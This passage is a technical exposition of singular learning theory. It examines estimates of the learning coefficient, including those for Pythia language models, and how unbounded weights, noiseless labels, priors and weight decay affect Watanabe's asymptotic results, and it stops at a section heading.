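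Where the Hessian exists and varies continuously, the inequality λ ≥ r/2 holds without analyticity. Let u be the coordinates along the r directions with positive curvature, and v the remaining coordinates. Near the optimum, K is strongly convex in u for each fixed v, so the values of u with K < t lie in a ball of radius proportional to √t. V(t) is therefore at most a constant times t^(r/2), and λ, defined by volume, is at least r/2. This argument covers the first ReLU setting when there is one hidden layer, so an apparent violation there would have to come from the estimate or from the finite sample of inputs.

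### Language models

The largest models with published estimates in the work discussed here are the Pythia language models, which Urdshals and colleagues studied at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At checkpoints throughout training, they compared the estimated local learning coefficient with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. As the estimate grew, the models needed more rounding levels, and the relationship was linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98.

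Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. Factorizing the weight matrices showed mostly the same trend, though it leveled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the estimates.

Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the number of rounding levels against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. The two may therefore be correlated only because both rise with training time. A stronger test would compare models that trained for equally long but differ in estimated λ.

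The absolute values of the estimated learning coefficients do not fit the theory. Urdshals and colleagues derive that the bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient, d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. Their estimates of λ are in the hundreds. With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of quantization levels, but they fit a line to the number itself. They acknowledge that their estimates of λ are unrealistically low for networks of this size.

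The settings explain part of this. They found that an inverse temperature of 1/log n made the estimates unstable, so they used nβ = 30, with γ = 300. By the single-direction formula, ignoring step-size error, a direction with curvature c then contributes c/(c + 10) of what it should, so directions with curvature well below 10 contribute little. The chains were also only 100 to 200 steps long, although the sampler adapted its step size to each weight.

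The measurement is also not very local. An estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the average loss at the sampled weights is 3.3 nats per token above its starting value, more than six times the rise allowed in the rounding test.

A kink is not the problem here, because Pythia uses GELU and normalization with ε > 0. The assumptions in doubt are others:

- The theorem that Urdshals and colleagues prove about compression assumes a realizable target, and no Pythia model reproduces the distribution of internet text exactly.
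- It also assumes a compact parameter space, which training did not impose.
- A local λ requires a local minimum of the expected loss, and a training checkpoint need not be one.
- Successive tokens are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe weakness and suggest treating each full context as one data point.

The sampler's settings are kept fixed across checkpoints, on the hypothesis that any bias then affects all checkpoints alike. This makes the trend within one model more credible than any single value. But the bias can still vary, because the sampler is pulled toward each checkpoint's weights with a fixed strength, and as the curvature changes during training, that pull can hide a different share of the directions in weight space from the estimate.

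### Calibration on networks with exact λ

Deep linear networks are the main check on the estimator at scale, because Aoyagi's formula gives their λ exactly. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) simplifies the formula to half the codimension of the optimal set, where the codimension is the number of independent conditions that define the set's largest part. For a general analytic K, λ can be smaller than half the codimension, which is why the paper calls deep linear networks "mildly singular".

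They also prove that, for a zero target, λ does not depend on the order of the layer widths. A network with widths 2, 10 and 2 has 40 weights, and one with widths 10, 2 and 2 has 24, but λ is 2 for both. An estimator that only tracked the number of parameters would wrongly give the two networks different values.

Estimating λ correctly for deep linear networks would still leave a lot untested. Their outputs are polynomial in the weights, so the test doesn't cover kinks or units that switch off. At a typical point of the largest part of the optimal set, the loss is quadratic in the directions that change it, so a method that only counted those directions would also get λ right.

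Networks with the activation x² are a little closer to those used in practice. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a formula for the learning coefficient λ of such networks with one hidden layer. With d inputs, p outputs and k hidden units, λ is half the smaller of k(d + p − 1) and p·d(d + 1)/2. The first number counts the d + p weights of each hidden unit, minus one per unit for a rescaling symmetry. The second is the dimension of the space of all quadratic functions with p outputs.

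The formula assumes that the units are in general position and that their contributions overlap no more than necessary, which can fail in small cases. With three inputs, one output and two units, the formula gives λ = 3. But the network computes a quadratic form of rank at most 2, and the set of such forms has only five dimensions, so λ is 5/2. Anyone calibrating an estimator on these networks would need to check the assumption first.

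Muta and Imaizumi's smallest GELU network is a harder test. In their third setting, two units have zero incoming weights and three have zero outgoing weights. The loss grows quadratically in six directions and like the fourth power in three more, provided that the outgoing weights of the first two units do not cancel. Hence λ = 6/2 + 3/4 = 3.75, which is less than 4.5, half the codimension of 9. An estimate near 3 would mean that the sampler had missed the fourth-power directions, and an estimate near 4.5 would mean that it had treated them as quadratic.

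### An experiment to isolate the kink

None of these comparisons changes ReLU's kink while holding everything else fixed. An experiment could do this by replacing ReLU(z) with GELU(τz)/τ and varying τ in two models whose λ is easy to calculate.

The first model predicts ReLU(x − b) for the target ReLU(x), with the same smoothing applied to both. Its λ is 1/2 for ReLU and for every finite τ, so a correct estimator should give about 1/2 in every case. The second model predicts ReLU(b) for the target 0, with b between −1 and 1. Its λ is 0 for ReLU and 1/2 for every finite τ.

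In the second model, the estimate for a smooth activation should stay near 0 while nβ is small, rise above 1/2, and then settle at 1/2. The change happens when nβ reaches roughly 1/Φ(−τ)², which is large enough for the output at b = −1 to be distinguishable from zero. This threshold is about 40 for τ = 1, 1,900 for τ = 2 and 550,000 for τ = 3. No feasible experiment would reach it at τ = 100, so the useful range is τ between 1 and 3.

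K has a simple formula in the second model and is an easy integral in the first, so one could run the sampler on K itself, with a weak pull, and set nβ directly. If the estimate then missed the change, the error would come from the sampler rather than from noise in the data. Repeating the runs with K_n would show how much the noise matters.

A larger version could use the earlier network with 128 hidden units and a zero target, for which the upper bounds on λ are 1 for ReLU and 5.9 for SiLU. The exact value for SiLU would have to be confirmed first, since an upper bound alone does not guarantee that λ differs between the two activations.

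## Unbounded weights and optima at infinity

Watanabe's proof needs a compact parameter space, but nothing in a network's architecture bounds its weights. Without a bound, K can get arbitrarily close to 0 along a path to infinity, and the proof may need infinitely many coordinate patches.

Infinitely many patches can change λ even if they all look alike. Suppose K = a²e^(−2b), with a uniform between 0 and 1, and b any positive number with prior density r·e^(−rb). The optimal set is the line a = 0, and the local learning coefficient is 1/2 at every point on it. But the near-optimal strip around the line widens as b grows, and for r below 1

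V(t) = (t^(r/2) − r√t)/(1 − r).

The exponent is r/2, which is smaller than every local value.

The sampling noise is also harder to control. Watanabe gives the example of fitting a·sin(bx) to data whose mean is zero. With a suitably high frequency b, the curve can pass as close as one likes to any finite set of noisy points. The training loss therefore has no minimum, and no bound on the noise holds for all b at once. This affects Bayesian learning less, because such frequencies have very little prior probability. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* notes that in Gaussian mixtures with unbounded means, the largest log-likelihood ratio grows like log log n, whereas it often stays bounded when the parameter space is compact.

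### A GELU unit with an unbounded bias

Take the earlier model that predicts GELU(b) for the target 0, but let b be any real number and set the noise variance to 1, so that K = GELU(b)²/2. Near the only optimum, b = 0, K is about b²/8, which still gives λ = 1/2. For large negative b, however, GELU(b) is close to −exp(−b²/2)/√(2π), so

K ≈ exp(−b²)/(4π).

This is never zero, but it soon becomes too small to detect.

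Give b a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. In the tail, K is below t once b² exceeds about log(1/(4πt)), and the prior probability of that region is roughly a constant times

t^(1/(2s²)) / √(log 1/t).

The region around b = 0 has a volume proportional to √t. If s is at most 1, that region dominates and λ = 1/2. If s is larger, the tail dominates and λ = 1/(2s²), which is 1/8 for s = 2 and 1/200 for s = 10. On a compact space, λ could not depend on s in this way, because every prior whose density is positive and finite on the optimal set gives the same λ.

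The logarithm in the tail volume does not fit the theorem either. For s above 1, F_n − nL_n(w0) grows like (1/(2s²)) log n + ½ log log n, which would require a multiplicity of 1/2. The zeta function has a square-root branch point at −1/(2s²) instead of a pole.

The optimal set here is a single point, so this is a counterexample to Drton and Plummer's remark that compactness is needed only when the optimal set is not already compact. The tail still determines λ even if we restrict b to values below 1, so that the log ratio has a square-integrable bound. The remark needs the further condition that K does not approach zero at infinity.

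The outcome also depends on the activation. SiLU(b) is about b·e^b for large negative b, so its K shrinks more slowly than GELU's. Under a Gaussian prior of any width s, the volume of the tail eventually shrinks faster than any power of t, so λ = 1/2. But with s = 5, the tail outweighs the neighborhood of b = 0 until n is about 10³⁵.

### Bounding the bias

If we restrict b to the interval from −5 to 5 and give it a uniform prior, the model meets the conditions of *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009), because the parameter set is compact, the prediction is analytic, and b = 0 reproduces the target. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

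At n = 1,000,000, K is below 1/n for all b between −5 and about −3.34, which is a sixth of the interval. The corresponding region around b = 0 covers only 0.06% of the interval. Without the noise, F_n − nL_n(w0) is about 1.8, while the asymptotic formula with the correct constant gives 7.6. The free energy is growing like 0.09 log n at this n.

At b = −5, K is about 10⁻¹², so ruling out the far end of the tail takes at least about 10¹² observations. The posterior moves to b = 0 only as n approaches 10¹³. Just before that, the slope of the free energy against log n rises to nearly 7, then settles at 1/2. The theorem holds again once the parameter space is bounded, but it isn't useful at any realistic n.

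A tighter bound on b would lower the threshold to about 120,000 observations for b between −3 and 3, and to about 1,000 for b between −2 and 2. But the network could then no longer have units that are almost completely off.

### Noiseless labels

Classification networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability they give to the correct label. If the label is a fixed function of the input, the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero, but a softmax or logistic output reaches it only with infinite weights.

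The simplest case has one weight w and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Let the true label be the sign of x, and let x be uniform on [−1, 1]. For large w

K(w) ≈ π²/(12w) ≈ 0.82/w.

There is no optimal w. A Gaussian prior of standard deviation s penalizes a large weight by w²/(2s²), and the best compromise between this and nK has a w of about (0.82ns²)^(1/3). The free energy then grows like

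1.5 · (0.82n/s)^(2/3)

instead of a multiple of log n. For s = 1 and n = 1,000,000 that is about 13,000, from a model with one parameter.

The growth of the free energy also depends on the distribution of inputs. If x is always 1 or −1, no example is close to the decision boundary, so K is about e^(−w). The free energy then grows like (log n)²/(2s²), which is still faster than any multiple of log n.

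The same drift occurs during training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) notes that if gradient descent drives this kind of loss to zero in a linear model, the predictor's norm must diverge.

Some recent theorems exclude noiseless labels by assumption. Those of Urdshals et al. and of Troiani and Murfet require the model to give every outcome at least some fixed positive probability. A network with bounded weights, bounded inputs and softmax outputs meets this requirement automatically, but it cannot give a noiseless label probability 1.

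### When a best-fitting network exists

Under squared error, the existence of an optimum depends on the activation. Consider two GELU units with opposite incoming weights and equal outgoing weights, and the target x². If A = √(π/2)/w², then

A·GELU(wx) + A·GELU(−wx) = x² − w²x⁴/6 + …

The error disappears as w goes to 0, but A goes to infinity. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove in *SAD Neural Networks* that this is unavoidable. A fully connected network with GELU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) or tanh units never equals a polynomial of degree two or more, because its output grows at most linearly far from the origin. If it matched the polynomial on enough data points, it would have to match everywhere, by analyticity and a related finiteness property.

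They also prove that a large enough network of fixed size can approximate the polynomial arbitrarily well. Gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, then sends the weights to infinity if it starts at a low enough loss. In their experiments, the weights also grew under ordinary optimizers, including on a handwritten-digit task with cross-entropy loss.

For the two GELU units, K falls in proportion to 1/A², while independent Gaussian priors on the outgoing weights add A²/s² to the negative log prior. Minimizing the sum of nK and this prior term over A gives a free energy penalty proportional to √n/s. This penalty grows faster than log n, so there is no finite λ, unlike in the earlier GELU example, where the path to infinity made λ smaller.

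By contrast, Dereich and Kassing (2024) prove in *On the Existence of Optimal Shallow Feedforward Networks with ReLU Activation* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any size and one output has a best fit to every continuous target. They assume that the inputs have a continuous density on a bounded region without large gaps, and that the loss is strictly convex in the prediction and attains its minimum.

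The proof begins with the functions that ReLU networks can approach but not compute. Two steep units with opposite signs make a ramp, which becomes a step as the slope goes to infinity. Dereich and Kassing add all such discontinuous limits to the set of candidates and show that the enlarged set contains a best fit. They also show that a steep ramp can always improve on a jump.

Suppose a candidate jumps from 0 to 1 at a point where the target is 0. Its squared error just to the right of the jump is 1. Replacing the jump with a ramp on that side reduces the average squared error there to 1/3. A ramp on the left would make the fit worse, because the error there is already 0. Whatever the target's value at the jump, at least one of the two ramps improves the fit, because squared error is strictly convex.

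This argument also explains why smooth activations are different. When two units with activation σ have nearly equal incoming weights and large opposite outgoing weights, their combined output approximates a derivative of σ. For ReLU that derivative has a jump, which is never the best fit to a continuous target. For a smooth σ the derivative is smooth, and it may fit better than anything the network can compute with finite weights.

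*Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner, 2022) compares ReLU with several other activations, including softplus, tanh and powers of ReLU, for networks with one input and at least two hidden units. Of these, only ReLU guarantees a best fit for every Lipschitz target (one with bounded slope). If the target is a step function, even ReLU networks have no best fit, so Dereich and Kassing's continuity assumption is necessary.

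Their theorem does not cover cross-entropy with noiseless labels, because that loss has no minimum at any finite output. If every label has some chance of being wrong, and that chance varies continuously with the input, the expected loss has a minimum and the theorem applies.

An optimum can exist without the set of optimal parameters being compact, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry lets that set extend to infinity. One can remove this symmetry by describing each unit by its direction, the position of its kink and the change in slope there. The directions form a sphere, which is compact, and kinks outside the range of the inputs add no new functions over that range.

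The changes in slope remain unbounded. Dereich and Kassing show that if the target needs every unit, all limits with a jump are worse than the best network by a fixed amount, so K cannot approach 0 through them. With two spare units, K can approach 0 while the slopes grow without bound, because the two units can have enormous opposite slopes and kinks so close together that their combined output is negligible. Spare units are also the reason λ is smaller than half the number of parameters in many of the theory's examples.

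### Optima on the boundary

If the loss keeps falling as a weight grows, putting a limit on the weight moves the optimum to the limit. In the classification example with inputs 1 and −1, restrict w to values between 0 and R. The best choice is w = R, and the excess loss near it is

L(w) − L(R) ≈ e^(−R)(R − w).

This is linear in the distance from the boundary instead of quadratic, so λ = 1, twice the value for a regular model with one parameter. Substituting w = R − v² gives the usual form, with K proportional to v² and the Jacobian proportional to v, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

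The limit again appears only with a lot of data. A learner cannot distinguish weights close to R until n exceeds about e^R, which is 22,000 for R = 10 and nearly 500 million for R = 20.

The shape of the allowed region can also affect λ. Let K = a² + b². If both parameters run from 0 to 1, λ = 1, but if b is restricted to values between 0 and a², λ = 3/2. Watanabe's conditions allow both regions. If someone chose a boundary for mathematical convenience, the learning coefficient at an optimum on that boundary can therefore depend on this choice as well as on the network.

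### Adding points at infinity

One can sometimes include infinity in the parameter space instead of excluding it. Watanabe remarks that if infinity is not a singularity, the enlarged space counts as compact and the same theorems hold.

The classification example with uniform inputs shows when this works. Let u = 1/w, so that infinite weight becomes the ordinary point u = 0. Near this point, K is about 0.82u, up to a positive factor. Suppose w has a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails shrink only as fast as 1/w². Its density in u is 1/(π(1 + u²)), which is smooth and positive at u = 0. So λ = 1, and at n = 1,000,000 the penalty is about 15, compared with 13,000 under the Gaussian prior.

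The Gaussian is the most common prior for neural networks. Its density becomes exp(−1/(2s²u²))/u² up to a constant, which vanishes faster than any power of u at u = 0, the point at infinity. This closely resembles Watanabe's own, seemingly artificial example of a prior that breaks the 1/n law, exp(−1/‖w‖²) near a single optimum at the origin.

For the GELU tail, the same substitution with u = 1/b turns K into roughly exp(−1/u²)/(4π). The loss is then the flat function, so λ is 0 for any prior that is smooth and positive at u = 0. GELU on the whole real line is not subanalytic, so the argument used earlier for ReLU networks does not apply. Kranz and colleagues work with a larger class of functions that includes GELU, which is enough to prove that the loss converges under gradient flow. But that class also contains exp(−1/u²), so membership in it does not guarantee a power law for V.

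Some paths to infinity in trained networks are easier to handle. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with smooth activations from standard random starting points. Many of these networks ended up in channels where two units' incoming weights approach each other while their outgoing weights diverge with opposite signs. The loss falls so slowly along these channels that the network appears to be at a flat minimum.

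They describe a channel by the half-distance ε between the two incoming weight vectors, their midpoint w, the direction Δ between them, and two finite combinations of the outgoing weights, a and c. As ε goes to 0, the pair computes

c·σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)·σ′(w·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit with σ′ as its gate. If σ is analytic, the network's output in these coordinates is also analytic at ε = 0, so the parameter space can include the end of the channel as an ordinary point.

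The price appears in the prior. Suppose that each unit has N incoming weights, counting the bias, and that the target is exactly the function at the end of the channel. K then grows like ε⁴ in the direction of ε and, in a typical case, quadratically in the other 2N + 1 directions. With Cauchy priors on the two outgoing weights, the prior and the Jacobian together contribute a factor ε^(N+2), so

λ = (2N + 1)/2 + (N + 3)/4 = (5/4)(N + 1).

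A regular model with the same 2N + 2 parameters has λ = N + 1. Here λ can exceed half the number of parameters because the prior density vanishes at the optimum. With Gaussian priors there is again no finite λ, and the free energy penalty grows like n^(1/3).

### Staying near the trained network

The local learning coefficient is defined on a small closed ball around one parameter setting, so optima at infinity don't affect it. For the global coefficient, Kurumadani similarly excludes infinity by assuming a prior with compact support. He requires the log ratio to be analytic only near the optimal set, and K to be continuous elsewhere.

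The local coefficient need not describe the full posterior. In the bounded GELU example, the local coefficient at b = 0 is 1/2, but at n = 1,000,000 the neighborhood of b = 0 contains only about 0.3% of the posterior probability. The local theorem correctly describes a learner whose prior excludes the tail, but we can infer little from it about a learner whose prior includes the tail.

A network that is still moving toward infinity is a harder case because it is not at a local minimum. The lowest loss in any ball around it lies on the edge of the ball, and the local coefficient is undefined, although an estimator would still return a number. The slope along one of the channels falls like ε³, so the sampler would treat that direction as flat. The largest curvature in other directions grows like 1/ε², which forces the sampler to take smaller steps.

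The stopping point also depends on the optimizer. Martinelli and colleagues find that gradient descent with step size η gets stuck once the largest curvature reaches 2/η, which happens at an ε proportional to √η. Two runs in the same channel with different learning rates would stop at different points, and their estimated coefficients could differ even though both approach the same function. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, would also stop the runs at a finite point.

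## Priors, weight decay and initialization

Watanabe's conditions on the prior are mild. The prior must not change with n, and its density may vanish only in the way an analytic function does. On a compact W, all priors that are positive and finite on W0 give the same λ and m. This is because each such density lies between two positive constants near W0, so V(ε) lies between two positive multiples of its value under a uniform prior.

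The prior then affects only the bounded term of F_n. For regular models, Watanabe shows that replacing a prior density φ₀ with φ changes F_n by −log(φ(w0)/φ₀(w0)), and changes the expected loss on new data only at order 1/n². The best prior for free energy can differ from the best prior for prediction. In Watanabe's example, a normal model with unknown mean and precision, the best value of a prior setting tends to 2 under free energy and to 4 under leave-one-out prediction.

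### Priors that are zero or infinite on W0

Let K = w² for w between −1 and 1, with a prior density proportional to |w|^a for some a > −1. The prior probability that K is below ε is

V(ε) = ε^((1+a)/2),

so λ = (1 + a)/2. A uniform prior has a = 0 and λ = 1/2. With a = 2 the density vanishes at the optimum and λ rises to 3/2, while with a = −1/2 the density is infinite there and λ falls to 1/4. Watanabe's conditions allow a = 2, so the free energy theorem still holds, but λ now describes the prior as well as the model.

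The density of Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so the prior gives more probability to regions of weight space where the predictions vary more. The determinant is zero at a singularity, so the prior vanishes there. Watanabe states that λ is at least d/2 with this prior, which removes the advantage that singular models have over regular ones.

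For example, suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and b and outgoing weight a, so the network's output is a(x₁ + bx₂). With uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, noise variance 1/2 and a zero target, K = a²(1 + b²), and a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2. Jeffreys' density is proportional to |a|, which raises λ to 1, equal to d/2. For many networks, Jeffreys' prior does not exist. In the a²b² model, a and b can be varied at every point without changing their product, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units has the same effect.

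Mixture models commonly use a Dirichlet prior for the proportions of the components. With two components, its density is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(α−1), where p is one component's share and α is the hyperparameter. Watanabe reports that changing α can switch the posterior between phases with different λ and supports.

Take two normal components with variance 1 and unknown means in a bounded interval, and let the data come from a single such component. Near p = 0, K is comparable to

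u² + (pδ²)²,

where u is the error in the overall mean and δ is the distance between the two component means. The first term contributes 1/2 to λ. The second can be small because p is small, which contributes α/2, or because δ is small, which contributes 1/4. The cheaper option wins:

λ = 1/2 + min(α/2, 1/4).

When α is below 1/2, the posterior concentrates near parameters that give one component zero weight. When α is above 1/2, it concentrates where both components have positive weight and their means coincide, and λ stays at 3/4 however large α becomes. A prior that vanishes on part of W0 therefore changes λ only if that part would otherwise have determined it. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) derives λ and m for the corresponding problem with two multinomial components.

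### Weight decay as a prior that tightens

Weight decay adds a penalty γ|w|² to the training loss. Since the training loss is usually an average over examples, the penalty has a constant strength per example. Cullen and colleagues interpret such a penalty as a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2γ). But that interpretation treats the whole dataset as one observation. The ordinary posterior contains the sum of the losses, n times the average, so the matching prior has variance

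1/(2nγ).

With γ = 10⁻⁴, the prior's standard deviation is 0.07 at n = 1,000,000 and 0.007 at n = 100,000,000. The theorems do not cover a prior that narrows as n grows. Keeping the prior fixed would require reducing γ in proportion to 1/n.

Let the model predict ab with noise variance 1/2, and let the true mean be 1, so K = (ab − 1)². Under a fixed positive prior on a compact region, the optimal set is the curve ab = 1 and λ = 1/2, as in the earlier case with a true mean of 0.01. Constant weight decay replaces K with

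J(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + γ(a² + b²).

For γ below 1, J has only two minima, at a = b = √(1 − γ) and at the same point with both signs reversed. The curvatures there are 4(1 − γ) and 4γ, both positive. The integral of e^(−nJ) is therefore about

e^(−n(2γ−γ²)) · π / (n√(γ(1 − γ))),

and minus its logarithm contains 1·log n instead of ½ log n.

This coefficient describes the shape of the penalized loss, but not the evidence for a Bayesian model. A Gaussian prior of variance 1/(2nγ) has a normalizing factor of nγ/π, which exactly cancels the log n term in the negative log evidence. The remaining term grows linearly with n because the prior keeps pulling the prediction away from the truth. The excess loss on new data tends to γ² instead of falling like λ/n.

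Both effects may be too small to notice. With γ = 10⁻⁴, the penalty starts to confine the weights along the curve around n = 1/γ = 10,000. The shift in the prediction becomes detectable only around n = 1/γ², or 100 million.

Weight decay does not always make a model regular. At exactly γ = 1, the two minima merge at the origin, where J − 1 = (a − b)² + a²b², and the learning coefficient is 3/4. In a deep linear network, rotating a hidden layer changes neither the product of the matrices nor the sum of the squared weights, so a continuous set of optima can remain however strong the decay is.

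The effect of weight decay also depends on whether the decay term grows with the loss term. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with random noise as the loss term becomes large. If the decay term stays fixed, it acts as a fixed prior that only multiplies the limiting distribution on the zero-loss set by a Gaussian factor, and λ does not change.

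### Why an initialization distribution is not a prior

Networks start from random weights, often Gaussian ones. The distribution of these weights only determines where training begins, so it is different from a prior, which enters the posterior as a weight on every possible final parameter. For example, if a prior puts all its probability on one point, the posterior stays at that point whatever the data, but a network that always starts from the same weights can still learn.

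The (ab − 1)² example, without weight decay, shows the size of the difference. Suppose a and b are drawn independently from a Gaussian with a small standard deviation s and then follow gradient flow. Both a² and b² change at the rate −4ab(ab − 1), so a² − b² stays constant and determines where on the curve ab = 1 training ends. Among runs that end near (1, 1), the final values of a have a standard deviation of about s²/2. If the same Gaussian is the prior, the large-n posterior gives a a standard deviation of about s/2 near that point. For s = 0.1, this is ten times the standard deviation across the trained networks.

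Noise does not turn the initialization into a prior. If the noise lets the weights explore the whole space, their distribution after a long enough run no longer depends on where they started, and a prior has an effect only if someone adds it to the loss. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the limits of infinite time and zero noise need not commute. Gradient flow takes the noise to zero first and then time to infinity, whereas the zero-noise posterior takes the limits in the opposite order.

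### Trained networks and posterior samples

All the endpoints in this example compute the same function, so different weights need not give different predictions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) therefore compares functions, treating two as the same if they classify a test set identically. It estimates how often SGD finds each function and the function's Bayesian probability, which is how probable it is among randomly initialized networks that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlate strongly, although the Bayesian ones vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Adding max-pooling to a convolutional network raised both probabilities for the most accurate function found.

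This is the best evidence that an initialization can behave roughly like a prior, at least over functions. It fits the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines this hypothesis as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions in weight space mainly determine which networks training produces.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They derive that SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. To test this, they trained many small networks on a two-dimensional classification task and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD and the approximate posterior favored different clusters, but after tempering, the two distributions differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.009. This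 agreement is partly a fit, because they chose the scale that sets the tempering by comparing their theory with the SGD results. They also multiply the SGD term by an arbitrary prior rather than deriving a prior from the initialization.

Larsson's analysis suggests why noisy training might tend towards singular solutions. In the a²b² example, consider weights that start on the line b = 0, away from the corner. Noise makes b fluctuate, and the fluctuations are larger when a is small. This causes an average drift of −1/a, which carries the weights to the corner, where the multiplicity is higher, and they stay there. In general, the candidate limit moves towards points where the volume of low-loss weights shrinks more slowly. Larsson derives this for analytic losses and noise of equal strength in all directions, but leaves open whether the full process converges to this limit.

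If a network can fit every label exactly, every example's gradient is zero at zero loss, so SGD's noise vanishes where Larsson's drift would require it. If the labels are noisy, the gradient noise on the curve ab = 1 is perpendicular to the curve. Cullen and colleagues argue that SGD samples from a tempered posterior, but they assume that the noise covariance changes slowly with the weights, which is not the case near a perfect fit.

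Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derive the final distribution of SGD in a solvable case. They split the network's function into independent components and assume that the layers stay balanced and aligned. Without label noise, the final distribution of each component collapses to the single value that gradient flow reaches. With label noise, it is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, which is also the form of a tempered posterior. So whether SGD resembles a posterior sampler can depend on label noise.

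The strongest case against the resemblance is a theorem in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) about recovering a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The learner writes the matrix as a product of wide matrices and draws their entries from a prior until the product fits the measurements. As the width grows, the entries of the product become independent Gaussians, so the measured directions carry no information about the unmeasured ones. A posterior sample then generalizes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from a small initialization does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case.

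Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, the sampling theorem keeps the prior's scale fixed apart from the usual correction for width, whereas the guarantee for gradient descent requires the initial variance to shrink at least as fast as k^(−27/2), where k is the width. A prior that narrow would itself favor products of matrices with small entries, which tend to have low rank. Second, the number of measurements stays fixed while the network grows, the reverse of Watanabe's limit. Alexander and colleagues also prove that depth helps sampling. For a rank-one target and a prior that normalizes the product, the probability of poor generalization falls like 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

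The amount of data matters in experiments too. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. It uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. For the paper's base model, the table compares the test accuracy of gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example.

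| Test accuracy (%) | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random network that fits | 28.5 | 66.6 | 75.0 |
| MNIST, gradient descent | 58.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random network that fits | 31.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent | 58.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 |

The gap shrinks from 30 to 14 points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. But for a deeper network on MNIST, it rises from 8 points at 300 examples to 13 at 600. Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles earlier experiments, because those that found random sampling inferior used at most 32 examples. Similar accuracy is a much weaker result than a similar distribution over weights, and 600 examples is far fewer than modern training uses.

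### A local prior around a trained network

Many uses of λ avoid having to choose a global prior by placing a local one around a trained network w*. If w* is a local minimum of an analytic expected loss, any smooth positive density on a small enough neighborhood of w* gives the same λ and m, as Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) recall in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*.

The prior has to be strictly local. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a Gaussian prior for its estimators. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so with enough data the exact posterior would concentrate near any better solution elsewhere instead of near w*. A prior that is zero outside a small ball around w* prevents this.

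With such a prior, the volume law near w* and Muta and Imaizumi's bound on the Hessian's rank still hold, since neither involves a learning algorithm. The free energy formula also holds for a Bayesian learner confined to the ball, if the data and the log ratio meet Watanabe's other conditions there. Comparing the free energies of two such balls shows which one a Bayesian learner would favor, but it doesn't predict which one SGD will reach.

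The law E(G_n) = λ/n describes predictions averaged over the posterior, so it does not apply to a single trained network. For a network that maximizes the likelihood, Watanabe finds an excess loss of about 1/(2n) times the largest value of ξ_n² on the resolved optimal set. He gives this as a reason why Bayesian prediction is better in singular models.

Weight decay causes a further difficulty because it leaves the network slightly away from any minimum of the unpenalized loss. In the (ab − 1)² example with γ = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000,000, an accurate sampler with a weak pull towards the trained weights would return about 1/2 using the unpenalized loss and about 1 with the penalty included.

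## Targets the network cannot represent exactly

Real text and images are almost certainly not realizable, meaning no setting of a network's weights reproduces their distribution exactly. The Pythia models that Urdshals and colleagues studied process sequences of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The probability distributions over such sequences form a space with about 10^9,600 dimensions, while the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. The distributions it can represent therefore take up zero volume in that space, and we have no reason to expect the distribution of internet text to be one of them.

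Image labels pose a different problem because categories can have sharp edges. *Deep lifts* (2026) considers a similar target, which takes one value on one side of a plane and another value on the other. A ReLU network can confine its errors to a fraction 1/n of the inputs only if its weights grow with n, but a compact parameter space bounds the weights.

Watanabe starts one of his 2022 papers from the statisticians' maxim that all models are wrong, and he defines λ for unrealizable targets too, meaning those the network cannot represent exactly. The difficulty with these targets is the sampling noise. Murfet and colleagues call realizability "critical to standard results in singular learning theory" and name relatively finite variance as the condition that must replace it.

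### What replaces realizability

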